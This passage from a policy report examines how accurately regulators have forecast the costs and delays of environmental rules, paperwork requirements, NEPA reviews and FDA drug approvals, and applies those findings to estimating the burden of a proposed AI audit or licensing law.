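| Oosterhuis and colleagues (EU) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The reviews are not fully independent. OMB took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, whose sample had more overestimates than underestimates, so OMB's other cases were probably split almost evenly between the two. Two of the people who wrote the British review had also worked on the 1999 comparison.

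In the four EU overestimates, the predicted cost was at least twice the actual cost. Dutch regulators were much more accurate. Their estimates for eight environmental rules totaled slightly over €12 billion, 13% more than the later figure, and only one was at least double the actual cost. Oosterhuis and colleagues attribute this to the country's relatively good statistics.

A stricter and more recent review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), found too little evidence to say whether the EPA generally overestimates or underestimates costs. It covered 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules issued between 1979 and 2010. Only three rules had enough evidence to compare the total cost with the estimate. The EPA had probably overestimated the cost of two, and had been about right on the first years of the third, a trading programme for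 sulphur dioxide. Its estimates of unit costs were probably too high for four rules and too low for at least two.

The EPA was worse at predicting how firms would comply. For 10 of the 13 rules, firms used different methods, or a different mix of methods, than the agency had expected. For example, the EPA assumed that most long-distance locomotive engines would be rebuilt to a new standard within ten years, but only 6% were. The most common source of error, which affected eight rules, was a wrong assumption about what would have happened without the rule. The EPA also misjudged innovation for six rules, sometimes by expecting too much. It thought producers would soon make large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, but they did not, which made the renewable fuel mandate more expensive.

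### A ratio above one need not show bias

An agency can overestimate costs most of the time and still be unbiased in the statistical sense, as long as its errors average zero. Simpson argues that both of the usual tests can make an unbiased agency look biased.

One test averages the ratio of estimated to actual cost, which can make unbiased estimates look too high. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, so an agency's best estimate is $100 million. The ratio is 2 if the rule costs $50 million and 0.67 if it costs $150 million, an average of 1.33. The agency appears to overestimate by a third, although its errors cancel out. Dividing actual cost by the estimate instead gives 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1. The overrun formula used in reference class forecasting also divides by the estimate, so it avoids the problem.

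The other test is to count how many estimates were too high, which is misleading if costs are skewed. Suppose an agency predicts $100 million for each of ten rules, and nine cost $80 million while the tenth costs $280 million. The agency overestimated nine times out of ten, but the total cost was exactly the $1 billion it predicted. Simpson gives reasons to expect such skew. One is that total cost is the product of two uncertain numbers, the cost per unit and the number of units. If each is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the product will be below its average about 60% of the time.

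Skew of that size would produce a split as uneven as the 12 to 2 split in the 1999 comparison less than one time in 20, so it probably does not explain the whole result. However, the rules were not a random sample, and real costs may be more skewed than in this example.

Simpson also ran a regression on 18 rules with usable figures: eight Dutch, six American, three British and one Canadian. If estimates are unbiased, actual cost should rise by $1 for each extra $1 predicted. The fitted rise was $0.95, with a standard error of $0.08, so the data are consistent with no bias, but also with a rise of only $0.80. In the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson cautions that failing to find bias in limited, noisy data is not strong evidence that there is none.

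The 18 rules show a wide spread of errors more clearly than an average bias. The ratio of estimated to actual cost ranged from 0.207 to 11.2, so one rule cost almost five times its estimate and another cost about an eleventh of its estimate. A small correction for average bias would do little to improve a forecast of any single rule's cost.

The rules that researchers have compared are also unrepresentative, since most are environmental or workplace-safety rules that attracted enough interest to be studied twice. According to *Three Myths about Federal Regulation*, published US rules rarely contain quantitative cost estimates, and only a small minority of regulations are environmental. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 comparison used tradable permits or charges, which account for a tiny share of regulation. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of those eight, so the sample may exaggerate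 agencies' general tendency to overestimate.

### Estimates of paperwork

An AI audit law would mostly require people to write, keep and check records. The closest official estimates are therefore the ones that US agencies make under the Paperwork Reduction Act whenever they require information from the public. The basic calculation is:

annual hours = respondents × responses per year × hours per response

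Agencies then multiply the hours by a wage to get a cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, assessed these estimates in *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018). It chose the Internal Revenue Service and the departments of health, agriculture and transportation, which together accounted for more than 85% of the government's estimated paperwork hours. It reviewed the 50 largest information requests at each agency, 200 in all, and examined the two largest at each in detail.

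GAO found errors in both directions:

- The agriculture department underestimated the cost of keeping records for food-origin labels by as much as $270 million, and in the same request overestimated the hours by 171,444.
- A health department request overstated the burden by about 12.8 million hours because of two arithmetic errors.
- The transportation department left 30 seconds out of a vehicle inspection task, which removed about 450,000 hours a year from the total.

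The agencies and OMB had reviewed these figures without catching the mistakes. Such errors can be very large. American Action Forum's *A $42 Billion Error* (2018) describes a correction to one health care reporting requirement that had been estimated to cost nearly $42 billion.

Many estimates were also incomplete. For 76 of the 200 requests, the agency had not converted hours into money. Of the 119 estimates for work by employees, only 35 included benefits such as insurance and pensions. Adding benefits at 33% of wages would have raised the estimated cost of state employees' work on one food-assistance request from $356 million to $474 million.

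The hour estimates were often guesses. The health department assumed that a pharmacist needed five seconds to give a patient a medication guide. It raised the estimate to three minutes after a distributor pointed out that some pharmacists had to print the guides. Such corrections were uncommon. Of 161 requests that agencies opened to comment through a standard 60-day notice, only 10 drew comments about the burden estimate.

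Only the tax service told GAO that it surveyed people who had filled in the forms, and it did so only for its two largest requests. GAO checked arithmetic and consistency but did not measure how long the work took, so it could not tell whether the assumed hours were realistic. It recommended better review, clearer notices and more consultation, but did not recommend measuring the hours afterwards. In early 2026, GAO recorded that the health department was still working on a new review policy.

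Without measurements of the time people spend on paperwork, a change in the official total may reflect revised estimates more than a change in the work. OMB (2020) estimated that the public spent 11.5 billion hours on paperwork in fiscal year 2017. Revised agency estimates added 61.65 million hours to that year's total, more than the 44.8 million added by new requirements that agencies chose to impose. Paperwork has no equivalent of the 25-rule comparison, so there is no distribution from which to calculate an uplift.

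### Why public projects overrun and rules often do not

Harrington and colleagues ask why, if new technology so often makes regulation cheaper than expected, it does not do the same for roads, railways and weapons programmes.

Estimates are low largely because promoters and the contractors who want the work both gain from a low figure. Once construction is under way, contractors can ask for more money. Robert Moses, who ran New York's public works for decades, reportedly gave low estimates deliberately and multiplied them after work had begun. The taxpayers who would lose from a low figure are rarely involved in preparing it.

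Firms facing a new rule prefer a high cost estimate because it is an argument for weakening the rule. They also hold most of the data and can challenge the agency in court. If an agency's estimate is far too low, somebody complains and the agency corrects it, but nobody has as strong a reason to report one that is far too high. OSHA overlooked cheaper materials that were already on sale when it predicted that a 1987 formaldehyde rule would cost metal foundries $11.4 million a year. The actual cost was about $6 million. Harrington and colleagues think the error would very likely have been discovered if the estimate had been too low instead.

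If this explanation is right, publicly funded regulatory programmes should tend to exceed their cost estimates, as projects do, and some evidence supports this. Costs are more likely to exceed estimates for the federal clean-up of toxic waste sites and for subsidised sewage works than for other regulation. But a study of federal water projects found a tendency to overestimate construction costs.

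Firms' freedom to choose how they comply probably matters too. Under a pollution limit, each firm can look for the cheapest way to reach the required result. A project plan specifies what must be built, so a builder usually has to finish a tunnel even if it proves harder than expected.

The rest of the explanation is which costs are counted. A project's final cost includes every item billed, so anything the planner forgot appears as an overrun. Estimates for rules routinely include equipment and operating expenses. They sometimes include legal costs and waiting time, rarely include the government's own monitoring, and leave out managers' attention and disrupted production. Later studies must use the same categories to make a fair comparison, so an item missing from the estimate is usually also missing from the "actual" cost. An estimate can therefore pass the 25% test while leaving out a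 large part of what the rule cost.

Nobody knows how large the missing part is. Researchers have tried to measure it by estimating how much a firm's total production cost rises for each dollar of reported spending on pollution control. One study of the steel industry found increases of up to $12. Another, covering 11 industries, found about $0.80, which would mean savings elsewhere more than offset the hidden costs.

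### From emission controls to audits

Most of the reasons why people overestimated the cost of emission controls apply less to an AI audit law. A developer could use software to assemble documents faster, but it could not replace the independent auditor with a cheaper device, because the law requires the audit itself. An agency estimating the cost of an audit also does not have to prove that a suitable technology exists, so it has less reason to choose an upper bound. Bills can also become stricter after someone estimates their cost. For example, an estimate for the original Massachusetts disclosure bill would have been too low once the Senate added audits and outside evaluations.

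The EPA expected each car factory to comply separately with a limit on paint fumes, but manufacturers lowered their administrative costs by choosing one approach for all their plants and building one database per company. An AI developer could save in a similar way by using the same safety framework for every model.

Two cases in the 1999 comparison resemble audits more closely than the rest. In one, Ontario predicted in 1988 that intensive monitoring of industrial waste water would cost nine industries C$43.6 million, but the actual cost was C$50.9 million, or 17% more. The predictions for single industries were much less accurate. The estimate for metal mining was about 248% too high, while electric power companies paid almost twice the predicted amount. These errors partly offset each other across nine industries, but errors would be less likely to do so across the few developers that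 a frontier AI law covers.

The other case is the EPA's 1992 vehicle inspection rule, for which the agency's cost estimate included the time motorists would spend waiting. In Arizona, the cost per vehicle slightly exceeded the estimate, and Fraas and colleagues report that waits for repairs were substantially longer than the EPA had predicted. The agency had valued an hour of waiting at a higher wage than the later study used, which hid part of the error. A forecast should therefore state hours and wages separately, so that later researchers can check each.

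The number of covered firms matters more for AI than it did for most emission rules. If a law covers five developers, adding a sixth raises the total cost by about 20%. A law can also change prices by creating demand. When power plants needed low-sulphur coal to meet the sulphur dioxide limits, railways with little competition charged them more to deliver it. Licensed AI assessors could also charge more if there were few of them. A shortage of certifiers has already delayed medical devices in the EU.

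For fees and labour, the record supports putting a wide range around an agency's estimate in both directions, but gives no good reason to cut the estimate itself. Agencies hardly ever check paperwork estimates such as the Commerce Department's figure of 5,000 hours for AI reporting. Estimates from industry deserve more suspicion. Hodges studied 12 environmental and workplace rules and found that industry's prediction was more than double the later cost in 11. When California tightened its limits on car emissions, industry predicted an extra cost of $788 per car and the state's regulator predicted $114. The regulator later put the actual cost at $83.

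Most of these comparisons leave out the cost of delay, which can be far higher for a developer than fees and labour, so delay needs a separate forecast.

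## How long US environmental reviews take

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, provides a long record of regulatory delay. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, including approving or funding private projects such as pipelines. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, explains in the Federal Register (2026) that the act does not mandate any particular outcome. An agency can approve a project that will damage a wetland if it has properly considered the damage. The developer's wait still resembles the wait for a license, because the agency must finish the review before it grants approval.

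### Levels and steps of review

Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, describe three levels of review:

- A *categorical exclusion* covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect on the environment. It takes an agency days or weeks.
- An *environmental assessment* covers an action that probably has no significant effect, or whose effect is unknown. The legal limit is one year.
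- An *environmental impact statement* covers an action with a foreseeable significant effect. The legal limit is two years.

To produce an impact statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent, decides which effects and alternatives to study, and writes a draft. It then takes public comments, responds to them and publishes a final statement. The last step is a record of decision, in which the agency announces what it has chosen to do.

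The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) covers 1,276 statements. On average, the draft took 2 years and 8 months, the final statement another 1 year and 5 months, and the decision another 5 months, for a total of four and a half years. Regulations at the time required at least 45 days for comments on the draft and 30 days after the final statement, so mandatory waiting accounts for little of the total.

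### The record from 2010 to 2024

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements and measures the time from the notice of intent to the final statement. The median was 3.2 years for statements finished from 2010 to 2018 and 2.8 years for those finished from 2019 to 2024. The annual median fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, when agencies finished 41% of statements within two years.

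Over the whole period, agencies finished 118 of the 1,903 statements within one year and another 424 in the second year, so the base rate of finishing within two years is 28%. Someone who knew nothing else about a new statement would give it that chance of meeting a two-year deadline, or about two in five if only the 2024 results seemed relevant.

Some statements took much longer than most, including 15 that took between 13 and 14 years. In the council's earlier data, which cover the time up to the record of decision, a quarter of the statements took more than six years, 7% took more than ten, and the slowest took 25. A developer would have had to allow about seven years, twice the median of 3.5, for an 80% chance of having a decision in time.

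The council collected data on how long reviews took but not on the agencies' original schedules, so forecasters can use its data to calculate a class average but not an uplift for overruns.

Review times vary widely by agency. From 2010 to 2018, the median time to a decision was 2.9 years for the Forest Service's 299 environmental impact statements and 6.7 years for the Federal Highway Administration's 124. Times also vary by project type. Zapatka and Landau found a median of 21 months for impact statements on solar projects, compared with 33 months for all low-carbon energy and transmission projects.

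### How the headline figure can change

The council's 2020 report, published during the first Trump administration, led with the mean time to the record of decision. Its January 2025 report, published a week before President Biden left office, led with the median time to the final statement. For statements finished from 2010 to 2018, the mean time to the record of decision was 4.5 years and the median time to the final statement was 3.2 years.

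| Years | Median to final statement | Median to decision | Mean to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | 3.2 years | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 2021–2024 | 2.4 years | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |

The council made the change because a few very long reviews pull up the mean, and because an agency may delay its decision for reasons unrelated to the environment. But a developer cannot build until the agency decides, and the expected cost of delay depends on the mean. The mean also fell less than the median (16% compared with 29%), which suggests that agencies made less progress on the longest reviews.

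The White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025) said agencies were completing the most complex reviews eight months faster than under the previous administration. This matches the fall in the median from 3.1 years for 2017–2020 to 2.4 years for 2021–2024. However, agencies had begun many of the environmental impact statements completed in 2021–2024 before Biden took office. For example, any statement that took more than a year and finished in 2021 had started in 2020 or earlier.

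Both measures start at the notice of intent, although some agencies do much of their research and consultation before publishing it. An agency could therefore shorten its recorded time by publishing the notice later, even if the whole process took just as long. The data also leave out supplements to earlier statements and reviews known to have been cancelled. But the council included pauses in the recorded times, even those that applicants caused.

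The largest omission is the roughly 99% of reviews that are not impact statements. Zapatka and Landau found that 91% of about 32,000 energy-related reviews were categorical exclusions, so the median duration of all reviews would be days or weeks. That median would be little use to the developer of a large pipeline, because many exclusions cover administrative tasks or research grants.

Data on environmental assessments are poor. The council cites an average of 9.6 months at the Department of Transportation, but that covers only assessments that the department both began and completed from 2021 to 2023. The average therefore excludes any assessment that took more than three years, and it includes those begun in late 2023 only if they were finished within a few weeks.

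### From a short duty to hundreds of pages

The act itself requires only a "detailed statement" on major actions that significantly affect the environment, and much of the procedure came later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Council on Environmental Quality Rescinds NEPA Regulations*, the council issued guidelines in 1971 and updated them in 1973 to cover public involvement and draft and final statements. In 1977, President Carter told the council to write regulations that would reduce paperwork and make statements "concise, clear, and to the point". The council issued the regulations in 1978, and the House Committee on Natural Resources (2024) counted more than 30 guidance documents that it issued afterward.

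The statements grew long. Newsday cites a study that found reviews often ran to nearly 600 pages. Zapatka and Landau found a lower average of 317 pages for energy-related statements before June 2023, but they counted every 500 words as a page and left out appendices.

Fear of lawsuits is one likely cause of long reviews. Agencies have an incentive to cover too much, because an unnecessary chapter takes only time and money, but omitting a topic risks a loss in court. In 2025, the Supreme Court said overly prescriptive court review had led "litigation-averse agencies" to take more time and write longer statements. The same incentive would apply to AI audits only if somebody could challenge an incomplete audit.

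There is no official figure for the share of delay that lawsuits cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) describes NEPA as one of the most frequently litigated federal environmental statutes, but also says it applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year. GAO's *Little Information Exists on NEPA Analyses* (2014) reported 94 lawsuits in 2011, down from an average of 129 a year from 2001 to 2008. The government won most of its cases. Even 129 lawsuits would be about one for every 800 actions, although they could cause much more delay than that ratio suggests if opponents mainly challenge large projects.

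Lawsuits usually follow an agency's final decision, so the council's durations leave out the time projects spend in court. They include the extra time agencies spend preparing a statement to withstand a challenge, but nobody can separate that from the rest of the work. The Regulatory Transparency Project, part of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, argues that court orders have delayed hundreds or even thousands of projects, though it says no one knows the true number.

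### What a review costs

Cost data are even scarcer. GAO found in 2014 that agencies did not routinely track what they spent on NEPA reviews. The Department of Energy was a partial exception because it recorded its payments to contractors. From 2003 to 2012, it paid them a median of $1.4 million and an average of $6.6 million per impact statement, ranging from $60,000 to $85 million. These figures exclude the department's own staff time. The average is almost five times the median, a much wider gap than for durations. A budget based on the median would therefore fall far short.

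A law of July 2025 may produce better data. According to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026), it lets a project's sponsor pay 125% of a review's cost to get a one-year deadline for an impact statement. At the Energy Department's old median cost, the fee would be $1.75 million. How many sponsors pay will give some indication of how much they value a faster review. A Senate bill summarised in Congress Docket's *CEQ annual report on NEPA’s impact on projects* would require the Council on Environmental Quality to publish staff hours, contractor costs and timelines every year.

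### Has the two-year deadline worked?

In June 2023, the Fiscal Responsibility Act set the first statutory deadlines for NEPA reviews. Agencies must report and explain missed deadlines to Congress each year, and a project's sponsor can go to court over some of them. But an agency may extend a deadline by as much time as it needs, as the Council on Environmental Quality told Congress in 2025, so a review can legally take three years.

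C3 News Magazine reports, based on the council's data, that 39% of the statements finished after the law passed took two years or less, up from 29% before. It is doubtful that the law caused the increase, because the share was already 41% in 2022, fell to 33% in 2023, and returned to 41% in 2024.

Those figures cannot show whether the deadline works. They end in December 2024, less than 19 months after the law passed, so any statement that took more than two years was begun before the deadline existed. Statements begun after the law passed were either finished in less than two years or still open, and the data include only the finished ones. The council recommends survival analysis, which also counts open reviews. Another problem, which Mallory (2024) notes in *Reports to Congress on Deadlines under the National Environmental Policy Act*, is that Congress did not say whether the deadlines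 applied to reviews already under way.

Statements begun in the law's first 18 months have now passed the two-year mark, so a better test is possible. However, the January 2025 report is still the newest timeline report in the Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Publications and Reports*. The council has also sent Congress a government-wide list of deadlines missed up to 3 June 2025, described in its *Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines*. The first impact statements begun under the law reached two years only that day, so the list provides almost no evidence about whether later ones will finish on time.

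Page counts offer an earlier sign of how agencies respond to the 2023 law, which limits impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 if the proposal is extraordinarily complex, not counting appendices. Zapatka and Landau found that the average energy-related statement fell from 317 pages to 269 after the law passed, but 35% still exceeded 300. They did not examine whether agencies had moved material into appendices.

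Agencies sometimes review a whole programme first and then reuse that work in shorter statements for individual projects, which can also save time. Zapatka and Landau found that these project statements took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 days for standard ones, but the programme reviews took a median of 914 days. On those figures, total review time falls only if at least two projects use the same programme review. The samples were small, so the break-even point is uncertain.

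### The ruling and reforms since 2025

On 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to give "substantial deference" to an agency's reasonable conclusions in a NEPA review. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned a planned railway in Utah. Agencies can write shorter statements if they trust judges to defer, but they may wait to see how lower courts apply the ruling.

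The rules changed at the same time. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Carter's order, and the council then withdrew its NEPA regulations, concluding that it might lack authority to issue binding ones without the order. It finalized the withdrawal in January 2026, after many agencies had replaced their own procedures.

Congress has since changed the law again. Geman (2026) reports in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* that the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), signed on 3 December 2026, limits lawsuits and the scope and length of reviews. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), opponents now have 150 days to sue instead of six years, and only those who commented on the review can sue. A court that finds a flaw can send the review back for correction but cannot cancel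 the project's approval. Johansson (2026) reports in *BAAJA and NEPA* that the Senate's text also narrows the set of actions that need a review and adds categorical exclusions.

The limits on lawsuits mainly affect the period after a decision, which the council's figures don't cover. They could shorten reviews only if agencies become less cautious. The new exclusions could even raise the median time for impact statements if they remove the simpler projects.

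Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. A statement begun that day and finished on its two-year deadline would appear in June 2029, and evidence on slower reviews will come later. Researchers will also struggle to separate the effects of the deadline, the ruling and the new law, because most reviews begun since 2023 will have been subject to more than one. The 28% base rate comes from reviews under the old rules, and nobody yet knows how much to adjust it for the new ones.

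### Does review delay projects?

Critics of NEPA treat most of the review time as delay. The Regulatory Transparency Project argues that compliance commonly adds five years or more to federal projects that need an impact statement, and holds up thousands of smaller actions, some for two years or more. The House Committee on Natural Resources (2025) also blames the process for unwieldy documents, excessive timelines and frivolous lawsuits.

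The five-year figure is higher than even the mean time to a decision, although that mean excludes work before the notice of intent and lawsuits after the decision. The five-year figure also counts the whole review as delay, when a developer may spend part of that time raising money, buying land or obtaining other permits. Agencies often use the same process to meet their duties under other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, so repealing NEPA would not remove all of the work.

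Defenders of environmental review point to other causes of delay. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, concludes that review is rarely the main reason a project is late. Zapatka and Landau mention financing, agency staffing, supply chains and local opposition. They also cite research that fewer than 5% of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 needed an environmental impact statement. But that figure covers only completed projects, so it leaves out any that developers abandoned, moved or never proposed because they expected a long review.

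The two sides are partly describing different projects. Most actions complete NEPA review quickly, while a highway or large pipeline can wait for years, so review could be a major cause of delay for the largest projects even if it is a minor one overall. To measure the delay, researchers would need to know when each project would have been ready to start without the review, and the council's data do not include that date.

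## Time and cost of drug approval

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the FDA must refuse unless the company has shown that the drug is safe and effective. This makes drug approval a full licensing system, unlike environmental review, in which an agency can approve a project despite the damage it finds. People who propose an "FDA for AI" usually have drug approval in mind.

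To get a drug approved, a company first spends years running trials to produce evidence, which the FDA then reviews. Only the review has a deadline, and most figures about the FDA's speed cover the review alone.

### What each part takes

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an industry group, calculated in 2021 that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from their first human trial to approval. The trials took 9.2 years and the regulator's review took 1.3, so halving the review time would shorten the total by only about 6%. Only 7.9% of the drugs that entered human trials, or about one in 13, were approved.

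The review is also the cheaper part of getting a drug approved. A company pays $4.6 million in fiscal 2027 to submit an application with clinical data, and half that if approval does not require such data, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. (The FDA's fiscal years start on 1 October of the previous calendar year.) Staff spend an average of 7,849 hours on an application for a new active ingredient or a biological product, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress, Prescription Drug User Fee Act, FY 2025*. At the agency's average cost per employee, that is about $900,000 of work. The fee is much higher because the FDA pools fees to support the whole review programme, which cost $1.76 billion in fiscal 2025. Fees covered 77% of that cost.

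Estimates of what it costs to develop a drug differ several-fold. Three choices explain most of the gap:

- **Failed drugs.** Sertkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, put the average spending on a successful drug at $173 million. Adding the drugs that failed along the way raised it to $516 million.
- **Cost of capital.** Investors could have earned a return elsewhere while they waited, and economists usually count that return as a cost. It raised the same estimate to $879 million. At an annual rate of 10.5%, $100 million spent eight years before approval counts as $222 million. At 7%, it counts as $172 million.
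- **The sample.** DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) used confidential data from ten companies on 106 drugs and reached an average of $2.6 billion, of which $1.4 billion was money actually spent. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public filings on 63 drugs, many of them from smaller firms, and found a median of about $1 billion. Prasad and Mailankody (2017) studied ten companies that had each won approval for a first cancer drug, and found a median of $648 million before the cost of capital. Their sample leaves out similar companies that never won an approval.

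None of these figures measures the cost of regulation. Companies would run some trials even if no law required them, because doctors and insurers want evidence too, and nobody knows how much companies would spend without the law. The $2.6 billion estimate covers the whole cost of inventing and testing drugs, not just the cost of getting FDA approval.

Delay can easily cost a company more than the application fee. Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2024), at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, estimated that a day's delay costs about $500,000 in lost sales. Ten days of lost sales would exceed the fee, although lost sales overstate lost profit.

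### From seven months to 33, and back

Under a 1938 law, a company could begin selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad. Companies now had to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, and had to wait for the FDA's approval. By the usual estimate, the average review took about seven months before the change and about two and a half years by the late 1960s. GAO later found that reviews of applications submitted in 1987 took an average of 33 months.

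Throughout this period, the 1962 amendments required the FDA to decide on an application within 180 days, unless the applicant agreed to a longer review. Applicants had little to gain by insisting on the deadline, since the agency could refuse an application it had not finished reviewing.

In 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency committed to deciding a set share of applications by fixed deadlines. GAO found the median approval time for standard drugs with a new active ingredient fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. BIO (2026) credits the law with largely ending the "drug lag", the years that Americans used to wait for medicines already on sale abroad.

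The law cannot account for the entire fall, because reviews were getting faster before it took effect. The average time had already dropped from 33 months for applications from 1987 to 19 months for those from 1992, though the new fees may have helped speed up the last of these. Berndt, Gottschalk, Philipson and Strobeck (2005) tried to separate the law's effect from this earlier trend by projecting how approval times would have changed if the trend had continued. Actual approval times fell substantially further than projected.

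This method depends on the projection being right. The earlier trend might have flattened anyway, which would mean the study understates the law's effect. Some of the extra speed could also have come from other changes in the 1990s, such as better management at the agency or pressure from AIDS patients, and the study would then overstate the effect.

Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and Fendrick (2003) found that reviews were faster when the FDA had more staff, and that it made no noticeable difference whether the money came from companies or from Congress. Together with the failure of the 180-day limit, this suggests that a deadline does little to speed up reviews unless the agency has enough reviewers. A forecast of a new licensing agency's speed should therefore consider how many people it can hire as well as the number of days in its statute.

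### How the review clock works

The FDA and the industry renegotiate the deadlines every five years. The current terms are in FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, which commits the agency to acting on 90% of applications within these times:

| Type of application | Standard | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| New active ingredient or biological product | 10 months after a 60-day filing period | 6 months after a 60-day filing period |
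| Other new drug application | 10 months from receipt | 6 months from receipt |
| Resubmission after a refusal | 2 or 6 months from receipt | 2 or 6 months from receipt |

The FDA gives priority review to drugs that would significantly improve treatment of a serious condition. During the filing period, the FDA checks whether an application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the review clock starts only when that period ends, so a "10-month" review takes about 12 months from the day the company applies. The FDA encourages companies to meet with reviewers at least two months before they apply, and the clock does not include that time either.

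The FDA can refuse to file an incomplete application. Its performance data exclude applications it refuses to file and those that companies withdraw within the first 60 days.

The FDA can extend a deadline by three months if the company submits major new information during the review, such as the results of another safety study, or if the agency discovers that it needs to inspect a factory the company failed to list. It can grant only one extension for new information per review cycle. A decision within the extended time counts as on time.

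A review cycle ends with an approval or with a *complete response letter*, in which the FDA explains why it cannot approve the drug yet. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, which starts a new cycle. The FDA has two months to review a resubmission with minor changes and six months to review one with larger changes. The time the company spends on fixes does not count toward the FDA's review time. If the company does not respond within a year, the FDA can treat the application as withdrawn, but the company can ask for more time.

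### Meeting deadlines while applicants wait

The FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications and other submissions it received in fiscal 2024. Many of the applicants still did not get an approval:

| Original applications filed in fiscal 2024 | Decided on time | Approved in the first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 47 of 49 (96%) | 76% |
| Standard | 73 of 76 (96%) | 68% |

The two columns can differ this much because the FDA counts a complete response letter as a decision, so a refusal sent by the deadline is still on time. The approval rates are preliminary because four more standard applications were still in their first review. Approving all four would raise the standard rate from 68% to about 73%. Even 68% is higher than the rate for standard applications filed in fiscal 2020 to 2023, which was between 50% and 56%.

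The agency's case histories show how much longer a second cycle takes. The FDA approved 140 original applications in fiscal 2025, counting tentative approvals, and 134 of the approvals came by the deadline for that cycle. But 39 of the 140 had needed more than one cycle:

| Approved in fiscal 2025 | Number | Median time from first submission | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first cycle | 101 | 9.9 months | 9.6 months |
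| In a later cycle | 39 | 27.7 months | 35.0 months |
| All | 140 | 10.0 months | 16.7 months |

Fresenius Kabi's application for an epinephrine product went through five review cycles. The FDA met its deadline in every one, yet final approval took 50.3 months. The agency had the application for about half that time, and the company had it for the rest. Across all 39 multi-cycle applications, the companies accounted for 45% of the months. They caused some of that delay themselves, since one waited more than six years to try again after withdrawing its application. But a company that has to run another trial to satisfy the FDA may reasonably count the time this takes as part of the wait for approval.

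The deadline is a good estimate of when the first decision will come, but a poor estimate of when the company can start selling. Of the 62 standard applications approved in their first cycle, two-thirds were approved within about five days of the normal deadline. But a forecast would have to allow 19.6 months to cover 80% of the 140 approvals, and 35.6 months to cover 90%.

Even those figures are too optimistic for a company that has just applied, because they include only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. They omit companies that gave up after a refusal and those still working on a reply. Following each year's applicants until they succeed or quit would give a better estimate, with survival analysis to handle the unfinished cases.

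Extensions can also lengthen a review without making it count as late. The FDA's median approval time for standard applications rose from 12.0 months in fiscal 2022 to 15.0 months in fiscal 2023. The agency attributes this partly to an unusual number of applications for new active ingredients, many of which had three-month extensions.

The FDA does worse on goals that attract less attention. It met 25 of 32 procedural goals for fiscal 2024, such as holding meetings and answering questions on time. In fiscal 2025, it scheduled 83% of one common type of meeting on time, against a goal of 90%. Companies often need these meetings to settle a trial's design, so a late meeting can delay a drug while the FDA's review is still years away.

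### Do deadlines change the decisions?

An agency facing a deadline can rush an approval. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals bunched in the two months before the review deadline. Drugs approved in those months were more likely than other drugs to later need a severe safety warning or leave the market for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the study's data and found no significant difference after correcting them. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues repeated the analysis with more kinds of safety problem and again found more problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

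The deadline may not cause the extra safety problems among drugs approved just before it. Reviewers can approve easy drugs early, so the drugs left near the deadline are probably the harder ones, and these might have more safety problems however long the review took. The estimates are also imprecise because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons.

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) largely avoided the first problem by studying the dates of approvals. They found that approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. How hard a drug is to review has no obvious connection to the dates of national holidays, so this is better evidence that hurrying lowers the quality of review.

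Comparisons of the years before and after the 1992 law are more reassuring. GAO found that 3.1% of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. Berndt and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. These results are compatible with the studies of bunching, because the law also paid for more reviewers, whose work could have offset the harm from rushed decisions.

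Reviewers short of time can also make the opposite error and send the applicant a complete response letter for a drug they would have approved with another month. This meets the deadline, but the applicant has to go through another review cycle and patients have to wait for a useful drug. Researchers can count approved drugs that later prove dangerous much more easily than good drugs that the FDA delayed, so the evidence on deadlines mostly concerns dangerous approvals.

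### The staff losses of 2025

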